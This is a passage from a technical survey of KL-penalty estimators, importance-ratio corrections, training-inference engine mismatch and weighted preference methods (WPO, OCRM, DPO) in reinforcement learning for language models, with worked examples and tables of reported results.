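When $k_3$ is used as a loss, its expected gradient is that of the forward KL divergence, which averages over the reference policy's responses instead of the trained policy's. Tang and Munos (2025) point out in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* that this regularization is accidental, because it comes entirely from the term added to reduce noise. When $k_3$ is used in the reward, it gives the correct gradient minus the forward-KL gradient. These two gradients nearly cancel when the policies are close, which leaves almost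 no penalty.

To check these results, take the earlier two-response policy, with $\pi_\theta(A)=\sigma(\theta)$. The reference policy gives each response 50%, and the trained policy gives A 90%. The true divergence is 0.368 and its gradient is 0.198. The gradient is positive, so the penalty pushes A's probability back down.

| Estimator | Average value | Gradient in the loss | Gradient in the reward |
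|---|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ | 0.368 | 0 | 0.198 |
| $k_2$ | 0.285 | 0.198 | −0.101 |
| $k_3$ | 0.368 | 0.400 | −0.202 |

With $k_3$ in the reward, the penalty pushes the policy further from the reference. The estimator is 2.39 for B and only 0.14 for A, so the penalty falls mainly on the response that is already less likely under the policy than under the reference. The two gradients for $k_3$ add up to the correct 0.198, so using $k_3$ in both the reward and the loss would work.

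### A different optimal policy

The forward and reverse divergences are both zero when the two policies match, but they lead to different policies once training also pursues a reward. The correct optimum is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$. Tang and Munos give the optimum for $k_3$ in the loss as

$$\pi(y)=\frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\lambda-r(y)},$$

where $\lambda$ makes the probabilities sum to one. In simulations with 100 possible responses, training with $k_3$ in the loss approached this policy and not the intended one.

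Suppose A has a reward of 1 and B a reward of 0. At $\beta=1$, the correct policy gives A a probability of 73% and the forward-KL policy gives it 71%. At $\beta=0.1$, the correct policy gives B a probability of 0.005%, while the forward-KL policy gives it 4.8%, about a thousand times as much.

### Old samples and DeepSeek's correction

All these results assume responses sampled from the current policy. If an older policy $\mu$ generated them, even the value of $k_3$ is wrong. In the example, if $\mu$ produces A 60% of the time, $k_3$ averages 1.04 instead of 0.368. The PyTorch documentation page *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate* warns that on such samples $k_3$ no longer estimates either divergence.

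The remedy is the likelihood ratio $\rho=\pi_\theta/\mu$. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, pointed out in May 2025 that GRPO's penalty lacks this ratio, although GRPO's reward term includes it. Whether the ratio also corrects the gradient's direction depends on whether the software detaches it. If the gradient passes through the ratio, then

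$$\nabla(\rho k_3)=\rho\,k_3\nabla\log\pi_\theta+\rho\,(1-e^{-h})\nabla\log\pi_\theta=\rho\,h\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta,$$

which averages to the correct gradient. With a detached ratio, only the second term remains, and $k_3$ still follows the forward KL. In the example, with the estimators in the loss, the gradients are:

| Estimator | No ratio | Detached ratio | Gradient passes through the ratio |
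|---|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ | −0.300 | 0 | 0.198 |
| $k_2$ | 0.615 | 0.198 | 0.097 |
| $k_3$ | 1.467 | 0.400 | 0.198 |

$k_2$ needs a detached importance ratio, while $k_1$ and $k_3$ need an undetached one. In weighted DPO, by contrast, passing the gradient through the weight pushed down the probability of both responses. The ratio matters even on fresh samples, because its gradient is not zero there even though its value is 1. *EMA Policy Gradient* (Zhang and Ba, 2026) multiplies $k_3$ by two separate factors, one that changes only its gradient and a detached ratio that corrects for old samples.

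*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), DeepSeek's report on its open-weight model, adopts the ratio-weighted $k_3$ for each token and describes the resulting gradient as unbiased. This is correct for the penalty at each position, given the preceding text, if the software doesn't detach the ratio. Its main argument for the change is stability. When the trained policy gives a token a much lower probability than the reference policy does, the ordinary $k_3$ gradient pushes the token's probability up with an unbounded weight.

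For example, suppose a token has a probability of 0.1 under the reference policy, 0.01 under the sampling policy and 0.0001 under the trained policy. Before multiplying by $\beta$, the ordinary gradient pushes its probability up with a weight of 999. With the correction, the weight is $0.01\times6.9=0.069$. If the ratio were detached, the weight would be about 10.

The correction doesn't cap the ratio. In DeepSeek's objective, PPO clipping applies only to the reward term, so a token whose reward gradient is clipped to zero can still receive a penalty gradient. The report gives no training comparison alongside its argument that the correction should help, so it is hard to tell how much the correction contributed to the model's stability. DeepSeek used the method in a training stage that combined reasoning, agent tasks and human alignment.

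At least one later project, *Scaling the Scaling Logic* (2026), adopted the formula to train models on logic puzzles with checkable answers. It credits DeepSeek for the formula but describes its benefit as lower variance. *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026) leaves the penalty out of its main method, arguing that training for complex reasoning often requires moving far from the initial model.

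### The penalty on later tokens

Even with fresh samples and the right estimator, a token-level penalty in the loss omits part of the gradient for a whole response. It accounts for how an update changes the divergence at the current token, but not for how that token affects the divergence at later tokens.

In the earlier example of working through a question or guessing, suppose the trained and reference policies both choose each opening half the time. Suppose also that, after the opening, worked answers diverge from the reference policy by 2 and guesses don't diverge. The policies don't diverge at the opening token, so a token-level loss gives it a gradient of zero. The full gradient is $0.25\times(2-0)=0.5$, which discourages working through the question. DeepSeek's correction doesn't restore the missing gradient because it treats each position separately.

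Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, restore it by penalizing each token for the sum of $h_t$ from that token to the end of the response. They add this sum after GRPO calculates its advantages. GRPO subtracts the average reward of the responses to a prompt and divides by the standard deviation, so a penalty inside the reward would change both. If every response to a prompt is correct, the penalty is the only source of variation in the reward, so dividing by the standard deviation cancels $\beta$ and even a tiny penalty produces advantages of normal size. Yao and colleagues report that training collapsed when they put the penalty in GRPO's reward.

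Zhang and Ba argue that including the future penalty doesn't help when responses are long and rewards are reliable. In their tests on answering questions with a search engine, a method with a whole-response penalty averaged 10.6% accuracy, compared with 31.2% for ordinary GRPO. The methods also differ in other ways, so the penalty may not explain the whole gap.

### Training runs with each estimator

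Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) tested these predictions most directly in *A Comedy of Estimators*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 mathematics problems with checkable answers, using fresh samples and values of $\beta$ from 0.05 to 1. Their algorithm used the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt as its baseline and didn't divide by the standard deviation, which avoids the problem with GRPO's normalization.

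| Estimator and place | Prediction for fresh samples | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ in the reward | Correct gradient | Stable, with the best test results |
| $k_1$ in the loss | No penalty, only noise | Unstable at several values of $\beta$ |
| $k_3$ in the reward | Correct gradient minus forward-KL gradient | Partial or complete collapse at every $\beta$ |
| $k_3$ in the loss | Forward-KL gradient at each token | Stable, with lower test results than $k_1$ in the reward |

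The stable runs with $k_1$ in the loss performed about as well as runs without a penalty, as the theory predicts. At $\beta=0.05$, Qwen's average accuracy with $k_1$ in the reward was higher than with $k_3$ in the loss, by a relative 6% on mathematics tests and 19% on college physics, chemistry and biology questions. For Llama the advantage was 16% in mathematics and 4% in the sciences. Shah and colleagues also trained Qwen with each estimator in both the reward and the loss, which gives the correct gradient with either estimator. Both versions did better than $k_3$ in the loss alone.

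These results support the prediction that two of the placements are harmful, but are weaker evidence that the remaining bias of $k_3$ in the loss lowers accuracy. At the same $\beta$, $k_3$ in the loss can impose a stronger penalty than $k_1$, as it does in the two-response example. Since accuracy generally fell as $\beta$ rose, some of the advantage of $k_1$ may come from its weaker penalty. Shah and colleagues measured the forward KL and the randomness of the policies' outputs but concluded that neither directly explained the difference.

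They also trained two models on old samples. Qwen3-4B learned an arithmetic puzzle with delays of 5, 10 and 20 updates and $\beta=0.005$, and Qwen2.5-7B learned mathematics with a delay of 10. In this setting, none of the four placements gives an unbiased gradient for the whole-response penalty. Training was still stable with $k_1$ in the reward or $k_3$ in the loss, but it was unstable with the other two placements and without a penalty. Training with $k_1$ in the reward again gave the mathematics model better test results.

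*Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) compares the three estimators in the loss for diffusion language models, which don't write strictly from left to right. It computes the estimators on whole responses. Training was stable only with $k_2$. With $k_1$, the policy drifted without restraint and the estimated divergence became negative, while $k_3$ produced rare but extreme spikes in the gradient.

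Bias in the gradient can also help. Zhang and Ba compute the penalty exactly for the 32 most likely tokens and estimate the rest. On the search tasks, an unbiased gradient for the usual KL penalty gave an average accuracy of 36.4%. Adding a term that moves probability away from the most likely tokens raised this to 42.5%. An unbiased gradient for the forward KL gave 42.3%, so the forward direction of $k_3$ isn't necessarily a disadvantage.

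### When the error matters little

Setting $\beta=0$ removes the penalty and, with it, the error. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that a weak penalty, or none, can improve results in mathematics. When Shah and colleagues used fresh samples to train a model to predict the inputs and outputs of code, training without a penalty worked best. But their runs on old samples show that removing the penalty isn't always safe. Zhang and Ba also needed a small penalty to prevent collapse when they trained all of a model's parameters.

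A small positive $\beta$ scales down the error in each update, but it doesn't guarantee a small error at convergence. In the two-response example, the two optimal policies were much further apart at $\beta=0.1$ than at $\beta=1$. The choice of divergence matters least when the policy stays close to the reference, because the forward and reverse divergences are then nearly equal.

Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics and found that, at the same KL divergence, $k_3$ in the loss achieved about the same training reward as the correct gradient. The difference was large when they trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, starting from a large divergence. The correct token-level gradient steadily reduced the divergence, while $k_3$ made little progress. Gradients that included the effect on later tokens worked even better than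 the token-level gradient.

Training on human preferences may be more sensitive to these errors than training on checkable answers, because it relies on the penalty to keep the policy where the reward model is accurate. The controlled comparisons by Shah and colleagues, Tang and Munos, and Zhang and Ba didn't use a learned reward model, so they don't measure how much more a policy would exploit a reward model's mistakes if the penalty were biased.

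## Direct measurements of gradient bias

We can calculate the exact bias of a gradient estimate if we know the probability of every response. A language model has too many possible responses for that, so researchers either estimate the true gradient from fresh samples or train a second model without the sampling mismatch and compare the two runs. The studies in this section used checkable rewards in mathematics or code, not human preferences, so they measure the error from sampling under the wrong distribution but not the error a flawed reward model would add.

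### Comparing old responses with fresh ones

Xie and colleagues built a training method, Ratio-Free Policy Optimization (RFPO), around the surrogate objective that drops the likelihood ratio. To compare this objective's gradient with the token-level one, they took a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model after 25 steps of training on mathematics and sampled 16 responses to each of 256 prompts. They split these 4,096 responses into 32 small batches and trained the model on them for up to 31 updates. At several points, they computed both gradients on the old responses and compared each with the ordinary policy gradient on 4,096 fresh responses from the updated model.

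Even an unbiased estimate would differ from the yardstick, because both come from finite samples. Xie and colleagues estimated this noise by splitting each prompt's responses in half and comparing the two halves' gradients. They then divided the squared distance between estimate and yardstick by the noise. A value near 1 means no detectable bias, and a value of 10 means that the squared bias is nine times the noise. They ran the probe on one checkpoint from an RFPO run, using RFPO's updates, and on one from a GRPO run, using GRPO's updates. The last two columns give the mean squared error of a single small batch's gradient, in thousandths:

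| Checkpoint | Updates | Distance/noise, token-level ratio | Distance/noise, no ratio | Error, token-level ratio | Error, no ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFPO run | 4 | 4.8 | 1.0 | 4.25 | 3.59 |
| RFPO run | 8 | 15.5 | 1.1 | 6.71 | 3.73 |
| RFPO run | 16 | 26.3 | 1.4 | 9.58 | 3.84 |
| RFPO run | 31 | 27.5 | 1.7 | 9.60 | 3.82 |
| GRPO run | 4 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 2.34 | 2.51 |
| GRPO run | 8 | 2.1 | 1.1 | 2.31 | 2.49 |
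| GRPO run | 16 | 9.3 | 1.4 | 3.23 | 2.55 |
| GRPO run | 31 | 10.3 | 3.9 | 3.27 | 2.60 |

The 2.5-fold difference in error mentioned earlier comes from the RFPO checkpoint, where squared bias eventually makes up about 60% of the token-level gradient's total error. At the GRPO checkpoint, the token-level gradient has about 7% less error than the ratio-free gradient after four to eight updates, because its variance is lower, and only 1.3 times as much error after 16 or more updates.

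The larger factor comes from a training path that RFPO's updates produced, which a system using ratios wouldn't follow. The GRPO checkpoint is therefore more relevant to someone deciding whether to remove the ratio from an existing GRPO system.

The reference gradient is noisy, with a signal-to-noise ratio that Xie and colleagues put at about 1. They drew one fresh batch at each point and computed gradients only for the model's last two layers and final normalization. The measurement can't distinguish values between 1 and 2, a range that includes nearly all the ratio-free results. *GradAlign* (2026) illustrates how many samples such comparisons need. It estimated the cosine similarity between gradients twice with different random seeds, and the two sets of scores had a correlation of only 0.30 with 32 responses per problem, 0.49 with 128 and 0.79 with 512. The RFPO reference gradient should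 be less noisy than its 16 responses per prompt suggest, because it is averaged over 256 prompts.

Noise can't explain values of 10 to 27. If the noise in the reference estimate is about as large as the true gradient, a value of 27.5 implies a bias at least five times as large as that gradient. The effect was much weaker when the probe started from the initial model. The value for the token-level gradient then reached only 1.8 to 2.0 with RFPO's updates, and neither gradient showed a growing bias with GRPO's updates. The probe included no checkpoints after step 25.

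### Why a token's ratio can add bias

A partial correction can make an estimate worse if the error it removes was offsetting one that remains. In the earlier example, a model either works through a question or guesses. Suppose the sampling policy opened 90% of its responses by showing its working, and its worked answers were right 10% of the time and its guesses 50%. After several updates on that batch, the trained policy chooses each opening half the time, and its worked answers are now right 90% of the time, while its guesses are still right 50% of the time. The true gradient for the opening is $0.25\times(0.9-0.5)=+0.1$, which favors working.

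The batch's average reward is 0.14. With that as the baseline, the old worked answers have an average advantage of −0.04 and the guesses 0.36. Before any clipping, the two estimates are:

$$\text{no ratio:}\quad 0.9\times0.5\times(-0.04)-0.1\times0.5\times0.36=-0.036,$$

$$\text{token-level ratio:}\quad 0.5\times0.5\times(-0.04)-0.5\times0.5\times0.36=-0.1.$$

Both estimates have the wrong sign because the stored rewards reflect how badly the old policy worked. Guesses were rare in the batch, so their opening token gets a ratio of 5, which makes the error worse by magnifying an outdated comparison. The full response-level ratio would also correct for the new success rate and recover +0.1.

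Such errors can build up over a long response. After 31 updates, the logarithm of the response-level ratio had an average magnitude of 8.6 at the RFPO checkpoint and 11.7 at the GRPO checkpoint, equivalent to factors of about 5,000 and 120,000. The average change per token within a response was usually below 1%.

Xie and colleagues also point to a feedback effect. If one update makes a token more likely, its ratio exceeds 1 at the next update, which then gives the token more weight. PPO clipping stops this at a ratio of 1.2 when the advantage is positive. When the advantage is negative, the weight can grow until the ratio reaches 3, where their software cuts it off.

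The probe doesn't isolate the effect of the ratio, because the two gradients also used different masks. RFPO removes a token's gradient when the token's probability has moved by more than 0.1 in the favored direction. A token that starts at a probability of 0.001 reaches PPO's upper limit at 0.0012 but reaches RFPO's only at 0.101. Some of the measured bias may therefore come from PPO's clipping.

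### Training with and without the ratio

Training runs separate the two explanations better. The old policy's probabilities can come from the training engine, which recomputes them, or from the generation engine's logs. Xie and colleagues tried both on mathematics (MATH-500) and code (LiveCodeBench), with these accuracies in percent:

| Updates per batch | Old probabilities from | GRPO, math | RFPO, math | GRPO, code | RFPO, code |
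|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Training engine | 87.9 | – | 66.7 | – |
| 8 | Training engine | 86.1 | 87.3 | 38.4 | 67.2 |
| 32 | Training engine | 82.4 | 87.5 | 23.5 | 66.9 |
| 8 | Generation engine | 71.8 | 86.6 | 4.1 | 66.9 |
| 32 | Generation engine | 78.6 | 79.4 | 29.4 | 56.8 |

With one update per batch, the methods are almost identical, so the first row serves as the target for both. RFPO matches that target with up to 32 updates. Evaluating the same checkpoint twice changed the mathematics score by up to 2.2 points, so the two methods are effectively tied there at eight updates with recomputed probabilities. On code, GRPO falls below the untrained model's 41%. Most of the code results come from single runs, but two further GRPO runs with 32 updates also collapsed. The methods ranked the same on code with a second model, Phi-4-mini-reasoning.

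They then combined each objective with each masking rule at 32 updates per batch:

| Objective | PPO clipping | RFPO's mask |
|---|---|---|
| Token-level ratio | 81.8 in math, collapse in code | 86.0 in math, collapse in code |
| No ratio | 85.8 in math, 65 in code | 86.9 in math, 66–67 in code |

On mathematics, changing the masking rule helped as much as dropping the ratio. On code, under both masking rules, training collapsed with the ratio and stayed stable without it. This is better evidence against the ratio than the probe provides, although it covers one model trained with heavy reuse of each batch.

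Dropping the importance ratio isn't enough to make training stable. On a 100-problem subset of the mathematics test, RFPO averaged 91%, but only 61% without its mask and 59% when it trained only on good responses. *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* similarly reports that, with another rule for limiting updates, removing the ratio didn't harm stability but removing the limit could cause collapse.

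### Separating confidence from engine mismatch

A fixed cap treats a ratio of 3 the same way for every token. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this puts the bias in the wrong place when the ratios come from engine mismatch. Let $p$ be the probability that the training engine gives a sampled token and $q$ the probability that the generation engine gives it under the same weights. The likelihood ratio is $k=p/q$. Now compare the odds, using a quantity $\varepsilon$ called the log-odds displacement:

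$$e^{\varepsilon}=\frac{p/(1-p)}{q/(1-q)}.$$

Multiplying by $1-p$ gives $(1-p)e^{\varepsilon}=p(1-q)/q=k-p$, and therefore

$$k=p+(1-p)e^{\varepsilon},\qquad k-1=(1-p)(e^{\varepsilon}-1).$$

The ratio's distance from 1 is the token's uncertainty, $1-p$, times a factor that depends only on the displacement. If the training engine triples a token's odds, the ratio is 2.8 when $p=0.1$ but only 1.02 when $p=0.99$.

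The split is useful because the displacement has a similar spread at every confidence level. Yu and colleagues checked this on 12.3 million tokens from a mixture-of-experts model. The typical size of $\varepsilon$ varied by a factor of 1.8 across confidence levels, while that of $\log k$ varied by a factor of about 320,000. The largest displacement was 19.4, compared with 2.1 in a model without experts. Differences in which experts were used appeared to account for part of these extremes.

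After reinforcement learning on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, extreme values dominated the variance. Over 510,915 sampled tokens, $(1-p)e^{\varepsilon}$ averaged 0.16, but its square averaged 22.9. With exact token-level ratios, the resulting upper bound on the gradient's error is more than 20 times the corresponding bound without correction. The average of $e^{\varepsilon}$ was 7.07 and that of $e^{2\varepsilon}$ was 9.2 million, which together imply that at least one token's odds differed by a factor of more than a million. Because these averages depend so heavily on a few tokens, they could change a great deal in another sample. Ratios above 1 accounted for 99.96% of the variance in $k$, so an upper cap is enough to control it.

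Calibrated Importance Sampling (CIS) caps the odds factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ at $1+\lambda$, which gives the token a weight of

$$\min\big(k,\;1+\lambda(1-p)\big).$$

With their setting of $\lambda=2.3$, the cap compares with a fixed cap of 2 as follows:

| Token's probability $p$ | Largest odds factor under the fixed cap | Largest ratio under CIS | Largest odds factor under CIS |
|---|---|---|---|
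| 0.1 | 2.1 | 3.07 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 2.15 | 3.3 |
| 0.99 | 101 | 1.02 | 3.3 |

In practice, they replace $1-p$ by 0.005 when it is smaller, because otherwise the cap would act on rounding errors in the stored probabilities.

The fixed cap removes most weight from tokens the model is unsure about. CIS causes less than half as much bias as the fixed cap for tokens with a probability below 0.3, but more for confident tokens. Yu and colleagues also compared the overall gradient bias at 6,000 positions in responses from the untrained model. The bias was 0.0064 with CIS, 18% lower than the 0.0078 with the fixed cap. CIS added a variance of 0.0081, compared with 0.0132 for exact ratios. The researchers calculated these figures from gradients with respect to the model's output scores, without rewards, so the results describe the bias of the weights more than that of a real training update.

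They then trained three mixture-of-experts models on GSM8K, with three random seeds each, and averaged accuracy over five mathematics tests:

| Correction | Qwen1.5-MoE | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.0 | 35.8 | 68.3 |
| Exact token-level ratio | 32.5 | 35.5 | 68.7 |
| Fixed cap of 2 | 31.4 | 36.0 | 69.1 |
| Masking outside 0.5 to 5 | 34.2 | 36.7 | 69.0 |
| CIS | 34.8 | 37.2 | 69.9 |

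CIS had the highest average of the ten methods tested on all three models. Its lead over the runner-up was only 0.4 to 0.7 points, about as large as the variation between seeds. Yu and colleagues also tuned $\lambda$ on the first model, while the other methods kept their default settings.

The ranking doesn't follow the bias measurements closely. Masking came close to CIS, although it mostly removes tokens with ratios below 0.5, which contribute almost nothing to the variance. In another test, a fixed cap of 1.13 truncated about as many tokens as CIS did (4.3% against 3.8%), and accuracy on the first model fell to 8.9%. Yu and colleagues attribute this to where the truncation occurs. But the test didn't match the amount of weight removed, and a cap of 1.13 removes far more weight from each uncertain token than CIS does.

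All these bias figures use a target that corrects each token but leaves the earlier text as the generation engine wrote it. Exact token-level ratios have no bias by that standard, but it omits the error from shifts in the earlier text, which may be important. In *How Much Training-Inference Mismatch Can On-Policy Distillation Tolerate?*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) added noise to the generation engine's weights while a model learned from a teacher's scores of its responses. The error from shifted earlier text grew by a factor of 5.3 between a noise level that training tolerated and one at which it failed, while the error at individual tokens grew by a factor of 2.1.

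### A run without engine mismatch

Removing the mismatch between training and generation gives a reference that doesn't require estimating a gradient. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) introduces VeXact, generation software whose token probabilities match the training engine's bit for bit. It shares the training engine's model code and fixes the order of additions, so the other responses in a batch can't change the rounding.

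The researchers first used REINFORCE, the plain policy gradient, with one update per batch. They trained a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on mathematics. With vLLM, a standard generation engine, the training reward fell from 0.57 to 0.26 after step 280. With VeXact, the reward kept rising and reached 0.75. Only the generation engine differed, so engine mismatch was enough to cause the decline. Marek and Ryabinin attribute such instability to the bias that appears even with a constant reward, pulls the model toward the sampling policy, and accumulates with each update.

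GRPO with several updates per batch gave a similar result on a 1.7-billion-parameter model. Training reward stayed around 0.93 with VeXact. With vLLM, when the training engine recomputed the old probabilities, reward fell to about 0.40 within 650 steps, partly recovered, and then collapsed to nearly zero after step 1,665. When the run used the probabilities logged by the generation engine instead, reward declined to about 0.4 but did not collapse. Xie and colleagues found recomputation clearly better for GRPO at eight updates per batch, but their mathematics runs lasted only 208 steps.

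During the first 700 steps with recomputed probabilities, the average KL divergence estimates stayed close to VeXact's even though the reward was already in its first decline. The updates had become skewed, with a larger shift for tokens with negative advantages than for those with positive ones, but averaging over all tokens obscured this difference.

*GAC* (2026) proposes a different warning sign, the cosine similarity between successive gradients. This similarity stayed near zero when models trained on current responses. When they trained on stale ones, it moved away from zero before the reward collapsed. A persistent bias could cause this by pushing every update in a similar direction. But *GAC* tracks the absolute value of the similarity, which also rises when successive updates point in opposite directions.

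The VeXact researchers then tested whether corrections could recover the behavior of the mismatch-free run. Each version rejected whole responses whose accumulated mismatch exceeded a threshold. Rejection worked better when the mismatch was measured between the two engines under the same old weights than when it was measured between the current policy and the generation engine, a comparison that also counts ordinary learning as mismatch. Also truncating each token's engine ratio at 2 brought the reward closest to VeXact's and, in this setting, recovered most of the lost performance.

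The evidence for that recovery is a set of smoothed reward curves for the 1.7-billion-parameter model on mathematics. No run used truncation without rejection, so the experiment can't show what truncation does alone. Adding truncation also replaced the generation engine's old probability with the training engine's in the denominator of the ratio that PPO clips. Similar rewards don't establish that the gradients were similar, since rejected responses contribute nothing to an update and two different policies can earn the same reward.

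## Experiments that weight whole responses and pairs

The measurements in the previous section used mathematics and code. Researchers working with preference data have mostly compared finished models instead of gradients, so their results are harder to attribute to bias. Many of these studies use a reward model or GPT-4 in place of human judges.

### WPO and its weight

Zhou and colleagues introduced Weighted Preference Optimization (WPO) in 2024 to make old preference data behave like pairs from the current model. They imagine generating pairs of responses from the policy being trained, keeping only the pairs that already appear in the dataset with a label, and running DPO on those. Each pair would then appear in proportion to $\pi_\theta(y_w)\,\pi_\theta(y_l)$, so weighting the stored pairs by this product has the same effect.

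The probability of a long response is tiny, so WPO uses the geometric mean of its token probabilities, $\pi_\theta(y)^{1/T}$. But a response then gets a low weight when the prompt allows many good continuations, even if the model has just written it. WPO therefore divides each token's probability by $\sum_v\pi_\theta(v)^2$, the average probability of a token sampled at that position. If one token has probability 0.9 and its only alternative 0.1, their factors are 1.10 and 0.12. The geometric mean over sampled tokens is then 0.88, so the adjustment brings the weights of the model's own text closer to 1 but not all the way.

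Zhou and colleagues trained two models on UltraFeedback, a set of about 63,000 pairs that other models wrote. They also ran a hybrid version that included responses from the model being trained. The table gives win rates against GPT-4-turbo on Alpaca Eval 2, an automatic benchmark, after an adjustment for response length. Each figure is the mean of five runs, with the standard deviation in brackets:

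| Model and data | DPO | WPO |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, other models' responses | 20.6 (0.7) | 24.4 (1.4) |
| Llama 3 8B, other models' responses | 28.2 (0.5) | 33.8 (1.3) |
| Mistral 7B, hybrid | 37.9 (1.2) | 42.0 (1.7) |
| Llama 3 8B, hybrid | 44.2 (1.2) | 45.8 (1.3) |

If WPO helps by correcting for old data, its advantage should shrink when the data include the model's own responses. The advantage shrank from 5.6 points to 1.6 for Llama but rose from 3.8 to 4.1 for Mistral. On MT-bench, another automatic test, DPO and WPO had almost the same average scores when other models had written the data.

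Ackermann and colleagues object that WPO's weight lacks a denominator. The exact weight for a response is $\pi_\theta/\mu$, but WPO uses $\pi_\theta$ alone, which is proportional to the exact weight only if the sampling policy $\mu$ is uniform. In the three-response example, with sampling probabilities of $(0.6,\,0.3,\,0.1)$ and trained probabilities of $(0.2,\,0.3,\,0.5)$, weighting by $\pi_\theta$ gives the bad, fair and good responses shares of 0.46, 0.35 and 0.19. The bad response still has the largest share because the sampling policy generates it so often.

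The thought experiment behind WPO is valid, but for a different target. If no pair occurs twice, weighting by $\pi_\theta$ reproduces the trained policy restricted to the pairs in the dataset. The dataset still contains mostly text that is likely under the sampling policy, and correcting for that requires dividing by the sampling probability, which WPO doesn't do. Ackermann and colleagues accept that WPO's choice may be reasonable when the sampling probabilities are unknown, as with UltraFeedback. Taking the geometric mean also makes the weights much more equal, which limits both the distortion and the correction.

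In the paper's experiments, WPO did better than DPO in three of six settings and worse in the other three, although the paper describes the improvement as consistent. The clearest gain, from 43.7% to 47.0%, is the only one measured with several random seeds.

A comparison in speech generation was no more favorable to WPO. *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* trained a speech model to prefer human recordings to its own output. At $\beta=0.1$, the word error rate was 4.81% with WPO and 4.59% with DPO, both worse than the 3.87% before this training. At $\beta=0.01$, WPO had the lower rate, 25.57% against 29.78%, but both models were close to useless at those error rates.

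### Reweighting the reward model

Ackermann and colleagues apply the weight earlier, when fitting the reward model. Their method, Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling (OCRM), trains a policy with PPO, then refits the reward model on the original labeled pairs, weighting each pair by the product of its two responses' likelihood ratios. The refitted model should be more accurate on the responses the policy now generates. PPO then continues with the new reward model, and the cycle can repeat without new labels.

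A small demonstration uses the exact form of this weight. The responses are points in a plane, and the reward model is a network with four hidden units, too small to represent the true reward everywhere. Ordinary PPO first raised the true reward and then lowered it, while three rounds with reweighting came close to the optimum. This fits the earlier analysis of misspecified models.

For language models, they used summaries of Reddit posts and short chatbot requests. A large reward model, called the gold model, labeled the pairs and judged the results. The table gives win rates in percent against the datasets' reference responses:

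| Task and model | DPO | WPO | PPO or GRPO | OCRM, two stages | OCRM, three stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 43.7 | 47.0 | 62.9 | 71.4 | 73.6 |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 76.1 | 77.1 | 80.5 | 87.7 | 89.6 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 64.8 | 64.5 | 47.3 | 63.4 | 75.4 |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 70.3 | 71.5 | 64.9 | 78.6 | 79.8 |
| Chatbot, Pythia 1B | 12.4 | 10.9 | 21.3 | 25.3 | 24.5 |
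| Chatbot, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 67.6 | 64.5 | 66.1 | 68.5 | 69.5 |

Three-stage OCRM beat PPO or GRPO in every setting. When GPT-4.1 nano supplied the labels and judged the results, the win rate on summaries was 70.4% with OCRM and 57.0% with PPO.

But the weights can't easily explain these gains, because OCRM flattens them almost completely. With $\rho_w$ and $\rho_l$ for the two responses' ratios, the weight is

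$$\left(\frac{\rho_w\rho_l}{0.9+0.1\,\rho_w\rho_l}\right)^{0.001}.$$

The fraction can't exceed 10, so no pair gets a weight above $10^{0.001}\approx1.002$. A pair loses about 10% of its weight only when its joint probability falls by a factor of $e^{100}$. Ackermann and colleagues describe the exponent of 0.001 as close to a geometric mean over the 106 tokens of a chatbot response, but a true geometric mean would need an exponent of about 0.009.

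OCRM also changes the KL penalty by using the policy from the previous stage as the new reference policy, on the grounds that the refitted reward model is accurate there. In single runs on summaries with Pythia 1B, PPO won 59.6% of comparisons and the two-stage method won 68.6%. PPO with the new reference policy and the original reward model won 67.5%. The 1.1-point gap between this and the two-stage method is well within the variation between seeds, which had a standard deviation of nearly 3 points. The three-stage method won 71.7%.

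Lowering $\beta$ for ordinary PPO helped but didn't match OCRM, so moving the reference policy does more than weaken the penalty. Varying the exponent between 0.001 and 0.03 gave win rates from 70.0% to 74.4%, with no clear trend. The test didn't include an exponent of zero, which would have refit the reward model with equal weights and shown whether the weighting contributed anything.

### DPO's implicit penalty

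Nguyen and colleagues use the exact pair weight in DPO itself. They want to repair DPO's implicit KL penalty, which works as intended only on pairs from the current policy. To see why, write $\Delta=h_\theta(y_w)-h_\theta(y_l)$ and expand the DPO loss around $\Delta=0$, where training starts:

$$-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)\approx\log2-\tfrac12\beta\Delta+\tfrac18\beta^2\Delta^2.$$

The linear term pushes the preferred response up relative to the rejected one. The squared term holds the policy back, and it doesn't depend on the label, because swapping the two responses leaves $\Delta^2$ unchanged. If both responses are independent draws from a distribution $q$, the gradient of $\tfrac12\Delta^2$ averages to

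$$2\,\mathbb{E}_q\big[h_\theta\nabla\log\pi_\theta\big]-2\,\mathbb{E}_q[h_\theta]\;\mathbb{E}_q\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta\big].$$

When $q$ is the trained policy, the average score is zero, so the second part vanishes. The first part is twice the gradient of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$, so the squared term acts as a true KL penalty.

When $q$ is the reference policy, $\mathbb{E}_q[h_\theta]$ equals $-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$. The second part then makes gradient descent lower the probability of responses typical of the reference policy. That probability must shift to other responses, including ones that no judge has compared, and the effect grows as the two policies diverge.

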